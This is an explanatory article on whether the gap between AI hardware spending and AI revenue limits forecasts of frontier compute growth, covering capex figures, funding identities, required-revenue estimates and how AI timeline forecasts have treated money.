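# Does the AI revenue gap limit forecasts of frontier compute growth?

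## What is the AI revenue gap, and why does it matter to forecasts of AI progress?

The AI revenue gap is the difference between what AI products would have to earn in a year to pay for the computing hardware behind them and what they actually earn. In 2026 the hardware bill is several times the revenue. Investors follow the gap because they may lose money. It also matters to forecasts of AI progress because most of them assume that AI developers will get much more computing power ("compute") every year, which somebody has to pay for.

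### The money terms

Capital expenditure (capex) is money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, servers and data centers. *The finances of AI*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion in capex up front and then only $0.9 billion a year to operate. The company then has to earn the money back over the assets' working lives. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet told investors about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years.

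Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations before any investment spending. Free cash flow is what remains after cash capex. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta had operating cash flow of $32.79 billion and capex of $34.91 billion, which left free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026). Meta still reported an operating profit of almost $13 billion for the quarter, because it pays for a data center during construction but deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation over the following years.

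Run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. When a business is growing quickly, its run rate can be much higher than the revenue it received over the past year. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or speech) in the twelve months to June 2026. Scaling up June alone gives $175 billion, as the newsletter's founder, Azeem Azhar, explained in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview. Comparisons of revenue with capex therefore depend on which figure they use.

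Required revenue is the yearly AI revenue that would make a given level of AI spending pay for itself under stated assumptions. The revenue gap is required revenue minus actual AI revenue. Required revenue depends heavily on the assumptions, mainly how many years the chips stay useful and how much profit each company in the supply chain expects to make.

### Who pays whom

Some people and companies buy AI products directly from frontier labs, which develop the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example). Others pay an application company such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool and buys access to the labs' models. The labs rent most of their compute from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center owners (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), or from smaller specialist hosts such as CoreWeave. Hyperscalers and specialist hosts buy their chips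 mostly from Nvidia.

Adding up every company's AI revenue greatly overstates the total, because the same dollar is often counted at several companies. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarizes Exponential View's research, traces $100 paid by a Cursor customer. Cursor pays about $60 of it to Anthropic or OpenAI, which pays about $30 of that to a cloud host, so the three companies together record about $190 of revenue from $100 of customer spending. To avoid this double counting, Exponential View assessed about a thousand companies and built financial models of the main labs and of the AI businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which do not report their AI revenue consistently.

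The layers overlap. Alphabet designs chips, rents out data centers and owns Google DeepMind. Meta builds mainly for its own products and hopes to recover much of the cost through advertising. Money also enters the chain from sources other than AI customers, chiefly the hyperscalers' older businesses and the labs' investors. This makes it easy to look for the gap in the wrong place. Azhar cites SpaceX, which rents AI capacity to Anthropic and Google under contracts worth more than a billion dollars a month. He estimates that the Anthropic contract alone would repay in 21 months the roughly $26 billion SpaceX has deployed. That looks like an excellent investment on SpaceX's books, but the return depends on Anthropic being able to keep paying the rent, with its customers' money or its investors'.

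### What the compute is for, and why forecasters watch it

Labs use frontier compute, their computing power, for experiments, training runs and inference. Researchers run experiments, mostly at small scale, to find better algorithms, data and training methods. A training run produces one model, and its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, it takes. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Only inference brings in money directly. Experiments and training runs are for future models, so a lab short of cash could cut them without immediately losing customers, but its later models would be weaker.

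Forecasters give compute growth such weight partly because larger training runs have fairly regularly produced more capable models, and partly because compute is easier to measure and project than ideas are. Spending drives much of that growth. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a macroeconomic paper on the United States, estimates that AI compute spending grew by over 140% a year in both 2024 and 2025 (a factor of about 2.4), while raw compute capacity grew by over 200% a year (a factor of about 3). On these estimates, bigger budgets explain most of the growth in capacity, and better chips explain the rest.

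The same estimate puts growth in quality-adjusted AI output at over 2,000% a year, or more than twentyfold. Threefold growth in capacity accounts for only part of that, and better algorithms for most of the rest. Compute therefore arguably contributes less than algorithms do, though this split may understate its role, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need compute. How well algorithmic progress would hold up with less hardware remains disputed, and the answer matters a good deal to forecasts of AI progress.

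*An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter (You and Bye, 2026), describes a feedback loop in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI." The loop sustains itself as long as revenue covers the next round of hardware. When revenue falls short, the next round depends on cash reserves, lenders or shareholders, so a forecast that extends the compute trend is implicitly also a forecast of how willing lenders and shareholders are to pay for it.

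### The present scale

The spending side of the gap is well documented because companies announce their capex plans. After the third-quarter results of 2026, Fitzgerald added up guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and got $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, up from about $640 billion in January. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which also counts Oracle, puts the five hyperscalers' spending in their most recent quarter at $230.4 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

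| Measure | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2026: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | Company guidance, October 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Capex in the latest quarter: the same four and Oracle | $230.4 billion | Reported by the companies | PYMNTS Intelligence |
| Generative-AI revenue, twelve months to June 2026 | $110 billion | Exponential View's estimate, without China | Excess Returns |
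| Generative-AI revenue, run rate in June 2026 | About $175 billion | Exponential View's estimate | You and Bye |
| Generative-AI revenue, run rate in August 2026 | Approaching $200 billion | Exponential View's estimate | You and Bye |

The capex rows only approximate AI spending. They include some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, and even that division serves many customers who don't use it for AI. But the totals also leave out SpaceX, the specialist hosts and all companies in China.

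The revenue rows are less certain. Azhar acknowledges that nobody has audited the estimate, although his team's earlier projections turned out too low. The estimate also includes what the labs spend on training capacity at cloud companies. Part of that money comes from investors, so users may pay less for AI products than the estimated total. However, a total of generative-AI sales will miss most of the benefit that Meta says AI brings to its advertising business.

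Other published totals differ by far more than these adjustments would explain. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, lined up four for 2025:

- $37 billion, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, for generative-AI spending by American enterprises;
- $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide, from summing the run rates that vendors disclosed;
- $307 billion, from the research firm IDC, for what it calls AI solutions;
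- $1.478 trillion, from the research firm Gartner, for all AI spending worldwide.

Dubach considers each figure correct for what it covers. For a comparison with capex, the second is the closest in kind to Exponential View's figure, and the last is unsuitable because it measures total spending on AI rather than what AI products earn.

Revenue is also growing so fast that any figure soon goes out of date. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, by You and Bye's count. They are unsure why it grew so fast and whether the growth will last. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have become useful enough late in 2025 to produce a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Or each new level of capability may open a new market, in which case the growth could continue for several years.

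### Cahn's question

The best-known version of the required-revenue argument comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, who has updated it about once a year since 2023 using much the same method. His *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, started from the $50 billion a year that Nvidia would soon be earning from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Cahn doubled that figure to cover the energy to run the chips, then doubled it again so that the companies using them could earn a 50% margin. One year of GPU purchases would therefore need $200 billion of revenue over the chips' lifetime to justify it. He then made deliberately generous guesses about AI revenue, including $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and still found a gap of more than $125 billion. When he repeated the calculation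 in *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024, the required revenue had risen to $600 billion and the gap to $500 billion.

In July, Cahn (2026) raised the requirement to $1.5 trillion in *AI's $1.5T Question*. He calculated this figure in two ways. He doubled Nvidia's projected data-center sales twice, as before, and separately doubled about $750 billion of expected hyperscaler capex once, for margin. He expects the Nvidia-based method to understate future requirements because memory has become much more expensive and hyperscalers increasingly use non-Nvidia chips.

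The $1.5 trillion is the lifetime revenue that one year's capex has to generate, not a yearly target. Cahn puts the total for all capex since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 at roughly $3 trillion. As a crude estimate of the yearly requirement, $3 trillion spread evenly over six years, the life that Alphabet assigns to its servers, is $500 billion a year. Over four years, it is $750 billion a year. With revenue running near $200 billion, the gap would be between $300 billion and $550 billion a year, depending only on how long chips are assumed to last. If companies kept buying at the 2026 pace, the yearly requirement would rise until old chips retired as quickly as new ones arrived, when it would reach $1.5 trillion.

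The conversion is probably too strict for the newest spending. An average AI data center takes roughly two years to build (Cahn, 2025, *AI in 2026*), so much of the 2026 capex has not had a chance to earn anything and has to pay off through revenue in 2028 and later. The two leading labs' revenue has at least tripled each year since 2023. If the whole market's revenue tripled each year, it would pass $500 billion within a year. But the required revenue would also have risen by then. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a trillion dollars of capex in 2027.

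### Two rival claims

According to one view, AI spending that customers do not cover has to slow down, because cash reserves run out and lenders and shareholders eventually expect a return. Once capex stops growing, purchases of compute grow only as fast as chips improve for the same money, so experiments and training runs grow more slowly and AI progress slows too. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs expressed the underlying doubt in 2024 when he asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Cahn added that the owner of a railroad between two cities can charge a good price because few others will build one, whereas GPU time is close to a commodity and each new generation of chips makes the previous one worth less. On this argument, owners might not recover their costs even if their hardware is heavily used. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, as reported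 by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. Total spending could still rise, however, if only one of the five companies made a cut.

The opposing claim is that the buyers have both reasons and means to keep spending anyway. Cahn's own record gives this some support. His estimate of the revenue required rose from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion in under three years, and by his account spending growth picked up again in 2026. He argued on the Big Technology Podcast in August 2026 that the companies keep spending because they are pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can. In remarks quoted by Fitzgerald, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the build-out to investors as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said, "We can fund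 this plan." Demand has not weakened either. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. As for means, Meta (2026) reported $97 billion of operating cash flow in the first three quarters of the year and about $82 billion in cash and marketable securities. In October it announced a plan to raise roughly $95 billion more by selling shares, though about $60 billion of that would come from a later program of gradual sales that Meta warns it may never establish.

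## How does a revenue shortfall become a limit on compute growth?

Meta's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026, so the company had to draw on its cash, borrow or sell shares. Any company whose AI spending exceeds its income has the same options, and a revenue shortfall limits its compute only when those options can no longer cover the difference.

### The funding identity

AI spending in any year has four possible sources:

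spending = cash from operations devoted to AI + new debt + new equity + reserves drawn down

New equity is money from selling shares, and new debt is net of repayments. This accounting identity holds however badly AI products sell. AI revenue enters it only through cash from operations, which also includes cash from advertising, retail and ordinary cloud services. If AI revenue is $50 billion below plan, cash from operations is up to $50 billion lower than planned, but companies can still spend what they planned if they can borrow another $50 billion. The identity limits spending only if each of the other three sources has a ceiling, in which case companies can spend at most their cash from operations plus the three ceilings.

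Analysts expect hyperscaler capex to pass $1.1 trillion in 2027 and operating cash flow to pass $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The companies would then need about $200 billion from lenders, shareholders and reserves, even if they spent all their operating cash flow on capex and paid no dividends. Their dependence on outside money is growing because capex is expected to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and operating cash flow by roughly $340 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five hyperscalers' filings up to early 2026 and found that capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, the companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI did not model how the new data centers would affect later cash flow, so the extrapolation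 may understate free cash flow after that.

Companies already use the other sources. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and another $26 billion from partners including Google and Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*.

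Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, so some of the money it invests in Anthropic may come back as revenue. Counting that money as new equity for Anthropic and again as cash from operations for Google would overstate what the industry can spend. The identity for the whole industry should include only money from outside, namely customers' payments, the profits of older businesses, loans, and share sales to outside investors. It should also account for leases carefully, because a tenant needs little cash when it signs, but the owner of the building or chips still has to raise the purchase price.

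### The growth identity

The compute that a budget buys depends on hardware price-performance:

growth in compute purchased = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), hyperscaler capex grows about 70% and AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Purchases of compute therefore grow by a factor of about 2.2 each year (1.7 × 1.3).

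The result is higher with a newer estimate from Epoch AI, which calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). If spending still grew 70% a year, the computing power purchased would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or between 2.3 and 2.8 across the interval. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Both estimates rely on Epoch AI's records of chip sales, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

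Price-performance also improves unevenly. It rose about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With spending growing 70% a year, the amount of compute purchased would have multiplied by 1.8 a year in the slow period and by 3.4 in the fast one. A single year of slow compute growth is therefore poor evidence that money is running out. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new compute has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

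The identity slightly overstates compute growth, because chips are only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up about 60% of the lifetime cost of a one-gigawatt data center. If the other 40% did not get cheaper per unit of compute, a 49% improvement in chips' compute per dollar would raise overall compute per dollar by only about 25%, and compute purchases would grow by a factor of 2.1 a year. That is probably too pessimistic, since newer chips do more computation per watt and so need less power and construction for the same work.

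OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. For the whole industry's purchases to grow that fast with chips improving 30% a year, spending would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. If chips improved 49% a year, spending would still reach $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of gross world product, so $9.5 trillion would be somewhat under a tenth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

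The leading labs can grow that fast for a few years even if the industry does not, by taking a larger share of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

### From required revenue to a cap

An estimate of the revenue needed to support a given amount of capex can also be used in reverse, to find the most capex that a given revenue can support. The consulting firm Bain (2025) estimated that meeting the demand for compute it expected by 2030 would take about $500 billion of capex a year. Based on the ratios of capex to revenue that cloud providers have sustained, it concluded that this spending would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue. Bain estimated that even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and put everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research into new data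 centers, the total would still be $800 billion short of the required revenue.

Bain's ratio makes capex 25% of revenue. The same ratio can be built up from costs using figures in the Business Times article. Suppose companies spend $750 billion a year on AI hardware and write it off over six years. Once six years of purchases are in use, depreciation is also $750 billion a year. At Amazon's cloud division, other operating costs such as power, staff and sales are roughly twice depreciation. The same proportion here would add $1.5 trillion a year. Covering the combined $2.25 trillion and earning a 25% operating margin takes $3 trillion of revenue, or four times capex. Of each dollar of revenue, 25 cents covers hardware, 50 cents covers other costs, and 25 cents is profit.

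Inverting the ratio gives the capex that a given revenue supports:

supportable capex = revenue × 25%

The table applies this to $200 billion, roughly generative AI's run rate in August 2026, and to $1.8 trillion, Bain's later estimate of what existing AI markets could be worth by 2031. The last column uses $730 billion, the midpoint of 2026 guidance for the four largest spenders.

| Capex as a share of revenue | Capex that $200 billion supports | Capex that $1.8 trillion supports | Revenue that $730 billion of capex needs |
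|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (half of Bain's ratio) | $25 billion | $225 billion | $5.8 trillion |
| 25% (Bain's ratio) | $50 billion | $450 billion | $2.9 trillion |
| 50% (double Bain's ratio) | $100 billion | $900 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The 50% row corresponds to Cahn's single doubling of capex. The 12.5% row is harder to defend because, at the same profit margin, it implies other costs of five times depreciation, which seems high for a business that mostly runs chips.

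Other estimates fall well outside the table's range. JPMorgan calculated that a 10% return on its modeled AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), a note from the bank's asset-management arm, mentions estimates that the build-out could exceed $5 trillion. Spread over five years, $5 trillion is $1 trillion of capex a year, which makes the ratio of capex to revenue about six times Bain's. JPMorgan's $650 billion looks too low, because a 10% return on $5 trillion would take $500 billion a year and leave $150 billion for power, staff and replacing old chips.

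These disagreements change the forecast date at which capex reaches its cap. If capex grows 70% a year and the cap is fixed, doubling the cap delays that date by about 16 months, and a sixfold difference delays it by more than three years.

*$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Bain's 2026 update keeps the 25% ratio of spending to revenue. Bain projects AI infrastructure spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which would require $6 trillion in annual revenue and leave a gap of $4.2 trillion. Bain also expects hyperscaler capex to reach $780 billion in 2026. The two spending figures may not cover quite the same things, but growing from $780 billion to $1.5 trillion by 2031 takes only about 14% a year. If capex kept growing 70% a year, it would pass $1.5 trillion in 2028, and the $6 trillion in revenue would be needed about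 three years sooner.

### Testing the cap

The cap has already failed as a prediction of what companies will spend. At Bain's ratio, a revenue run rate of $200 billion supports $50 billion of capex, but four companies are spending more than fourteen times that in 2026. Their non-AI capex is far too small to explain the gap. Microsoft and Amazon have combined AI revenue of $60 billion to $70 billion a year and capex of around $400 billion, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. At Bain's ratio, that revenue would support about $16 billion of capex.

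Required revenue is the amount needed to make a profit. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) refers to the revenue required "to profitably fund" the data centers of 2030. A company that falls short earns a poor return or a loss, but it can keep falling short for as long as someone covers the difference. Bain warns that, because of the shortfall, "general progress could slow". That may be right, but it does not follow from the size of the shortfall alone.

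In October 2026, Gartner forecast $7.5 trillion of AI capex from 2025 through 2030, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). To cover that spending and its financing costs and earn a 12% return, data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030, but Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion. The 2030 cutoff is demanding, because chips bought that year will generate most of their revenue later. Gartner thinks owners could reach the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

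Gartner expects the shortfall to lead mainly to write-downs, with more than $3.5 trillion of spending exposed to them by the end of 2030. A write-down lowers the recorded value of an asset. It uses no cash, because the company has already paid for the hardware, and the chips keep running. Large write-downs could still frighten lenders, but Gartner thinks the hyperscalers "could plausibly sustain AI investments for years" from their other revenue, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026).

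Companies also don't need the full revenue until years after they start spending. In the Business Times example, the first year's purchases add only $125 billion to yearly depreciation. If other costs and margin stay in the same proportions, those purchases require $500 billion of revenue a year. The requirement grows by $500 billion with each year of purchases and reaches $3 trillion only in the sixth. Construction, which takes about two years, adds to the delay.

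Because of that delay, it makes more sense to compare today's capex with revenue two years from now. If AI revenue doubled each year, $200 billion would become $800 billion, which supports $200 billion of capex on Bain's ratio. If it tripled each year, it would become $1.8 trillion and support $450 billion. Assuming tripling instead of doubling multiplies the supportable capex by 2.25, slightly more than doubling Bain's ratio would, so the cap depends largely on a guess about revenue growth.

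Lenders also have to guess future revenue. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind that build-out, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The paper concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The debt is strong evidence that investors will lend against expected revenue, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Anthropic has been growing exceptionally fast, and Google and Broadcom, a chip designer, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stopped.

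### What has to be added

Turning a required-revenue figure into a compute forecast requires a ceiling on outside funding, a date when companies reach it, and an account of how investors respond before then.

The ceiling on financing differs by company. In its introduction to a panel of executives from the specialist hosts Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck in the build-out. Such firms have no large older business to draw on, and Gartner expects more than 80% of them to stop operating independently by 2030. The hyperscalers' ceiling is plainly higher, though how much debt they could carry is a much larger question. If a specialist host failed, a richer company could buy its chips, so existing compute would mostly survive, but the host's future orders would disappear unless someone else placed them.

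The date when funding runs out matters because growth in compute purchases compounds. If purchases grow by a factor of 2.2 each year, those in 2031 would be more than ten times those in 2028. A forecaster who is sure that funding will run out between 2028 and 2031, but not in which year, still knows little about how much compute the labs will have.

Investors may respond gradually. In the financing for Anthropic's chips, lenders who had Broadcom's backstop and were first in line for repayment mostly accepted 5.75% interest, while those with neither protection asked for 8.5%. Share prices can also move well before revenue does. In the month to October 23, 2026, an index of semiconductor shares fell 14% and CoreWeave lost more than 38%, although AI revenue had been growing quickly. Anthropic still completed its record share sale only a few weeks later. Funding can therefore stay easy despite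 a revenue gap, or tighten while revenue is still rising.

A rough example for 2028 combines the two identities. Suppose that in 2027 the hyperscalers spend $1.1 trillion, with $900 billion from operating cash flow and $200 billion from debt, equity and reserves. Another year of 70% growth would take capex to $1.87 trillion. If operating cash flow grew 23%, to about $1.11 trillion, debt, equity and reserves would have to supply about $760 billion, nearly four times as much as the year before.

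| Outside funding in 2028 | Capex in 2028 | Growth in compute purchased, chips improving 30% | Growth in compute purchased, chips improving 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $760 billion | $1.87 trillion | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| $200 billion | $1.31 trillion | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| None | $1.11 trillion | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

With no outside funding, spending barely grows, and compute purchases rise only as fast as hardware efficiency improves, assuming chips improve 30% a year. If disappointing AI revenue reduced operating cash flow by $100 billion while outside funding stayed at $200 billion, growth in purchases would fall from about 1.5 times to 1.4 times. But if the same disappointment led investors to supply only $200 billion when companies had counted on $760 billion, growth would fall from 2.2 times to 1.4 times. For the hyperscalers, then, investors' reaction to missing revenue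 threatens compute growth much more than the missing revenue itself.

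## What have forecasters of AI timelines assumed about money?

Forecasters of AI timelines, who estimate when AI will reach particular levels of ability, have rarely modeled investors. The earliest forecasts set a limit on what anyone would pay for a training run. Later ones mostly extended the spending trend and cited revenue growth as a reason to expect the trend to last. In 2026, one group also began using revenue to measure how capable AI is.

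### Limits on what anyone would pay

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that cost would soon slow the growth of training runs. The compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, at the prices Google charged to rent out its AI chips, the largest training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as a peak year of the Apollo program (about $450 billion at today's scale) by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

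The trend did break. It implied a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021, but the largest runs were still around 5 × 10²⁵ in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute still grew quickly, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on scale, but labs kept scaling at a rate they could afford. Showing that one growth rate is unaffordable does not establish which slower rate will replace it.

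Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI might be developed. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and evolution as reference points, and then asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Her spending projection does not depend on AI revenue. Once spending reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as GDP, so nearly all further progress has to come from better chips and algorithms.

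Spending on training runs has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra's assumption that it would double every two years implies growth of 1.4 times a year, while Epoch AI found in 2024 that it was growing about 2.5 times a year. The difference largely determines when the limit of 1% of US GDP starts to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, puts the compute cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. One percent of US GDP was about $233 billion in 2021. The cost of a run would take about 18 years to reach that level at Cotra's growth rate, but less than seven at 2.5 times a year, getting there around 2033.

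These early limits also influenced later forecasts. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that training costs had grown about threefold a year between 2009 and mid-2022, and used Cotra's 1% as the threshold for its own projection. Epoch AI assumed that future growth would be slower, partly because of the reasoning of Cotra and of Lohn and Musser. It said the estimate relied heavily on intuition.

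### Revenue as a reason to keep spending

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave revenue a larger role in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He described increasingly large training clusters, up to one costing a trillion dollars around 2030, with AI revenue helping to justify each step. AI Prophecy Index, a website that uses AI to help grade AI predictions, records his milestone as $100 billion or more in annual AI revenue for major technology companies by mid-2026.

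That was about right for the industry as a whole, based on Exponential View's estimate of $110 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, but no single AI developer had reached $100 billion. Companies committed the money without waiting for the milestone. In January 2026, the four largest spenders already planned about $640 billion of capex for the year.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run technically possible by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 took, and the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI left a full analysis of investment decisions out of scope, so the estimate is a ceiling set by electricity, chips, data and communication delays, and doesn't depend on whether anyone would pay for such a run.

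Epoch AI suggested that labs and their backers might be convinced to pay if, for example, a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and You and Bye report that the company's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion that month to over $40 billion a year later. If growth was smooth, OpenAI earned about $24 billion over those twelve months. That roughly meets Epoch AI's threshold, although the $24 billion covers everything OpenAI sold, including later models.

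*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. Labs' revenue had been growing threefold a year. If that continued, revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and labs would have clear evidence at each stage that the next investment was worth making.

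So far, revenue has matched or exceeded the trend. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to You and Bye. But the extrapolation is very sensitive to the growth rate, which Epoch AI gives as threefold a year in one place and two- to threefold a year in another. Doubling every year for five years would raise OpenAI's revenue from $13 billion to about $420 billion, while tripling would raise it to $3.2 trillion. The comparison with a $200 billion cluster also somewhat overstates how affordable the cluster would be, because revenue has to pay for inference, experiments and staff as well.

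The argument also depends on the feedback loop between revenue, compute and better AI continuing, with little analysis of what would happen if one part failed. Epoch AI calls investment the largest uncertainty in its compute forecast. It thinks that in a downturn companies might cut back on training and focus on cheaper inference, most plausibly if capabilities had stalled and investors saw more profit in serving existing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if revenue fails to appear, and that capability gains would then depend more on algorithms. Neither estimates how many years of delay such a cutback would cause.

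### The finances of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected the finances of a fictional leading lab modeled on OpenAI.

| Year | Leading lab's revenue | Leading lab's compute cost | Worldwide spending on AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
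| 2023 | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | $110 billion |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | $270 billion |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | $400 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | $600 billion |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

In Dean's forecast, the leading lab earns more than it spends on compute from 2026 on, so it has no revenue gap that threatens its survival. But the leading two or three labs each use 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, and Dean does not calculate whether everyone else earns enough to pay for the rest.

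In Dean's forecast, revenue mostly affects who gets the chips. Dean expects the leading lab to build its own data centers once its run rate nears $50 billion at the end of 2026, and gives Meta a shrinking share of the world's compute because its AI revenue lags. The total number of chips comes from a separate estimate of how fast manufacturers can expand, with advanced packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. A shortage of money therefore cannot reduce the total in this forecast, and Dean includes no scenario in which funding stops.

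Soon after publication, a reader objected that the revenue trend rested on two data points, OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. A defender of the forecast replied that other revenue data had several observations a year, though over only about two years, and that $100 billion was plausible for a lab whose AI had become as capable as the scenario described. The second point is reasonable. But the financial projections, Dean says, depend heavily on the scenario's rapid progress in capabilities, so they are not independent evidence that the money for that progress will be available.

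The projection was close. OpenAI's run rate of over $40 billion in August 2026 is near Dean's path, and Anthropic's, at a little over $60 billion, had already passed the $50 billion expected for December. Spending is also on or above the path, since the 2026 capex guidance of the four largest spenders alone exceeds Dean's $600 billion, though some of it is not for AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In Dean's production figures, it grows roughly 2.3 times a year. Two data points are still not a sound basis for a forecast, but this result counts against the view that AI 2027 was too optimistic about money.

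### Revenue as evidence of capability

The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates later and then earlier, at least partly for reasons unrelated to funding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A comment under that update proposed revenue as another indicator, for instance if AI coding looked likely to soon earn more than all software engineers combined.

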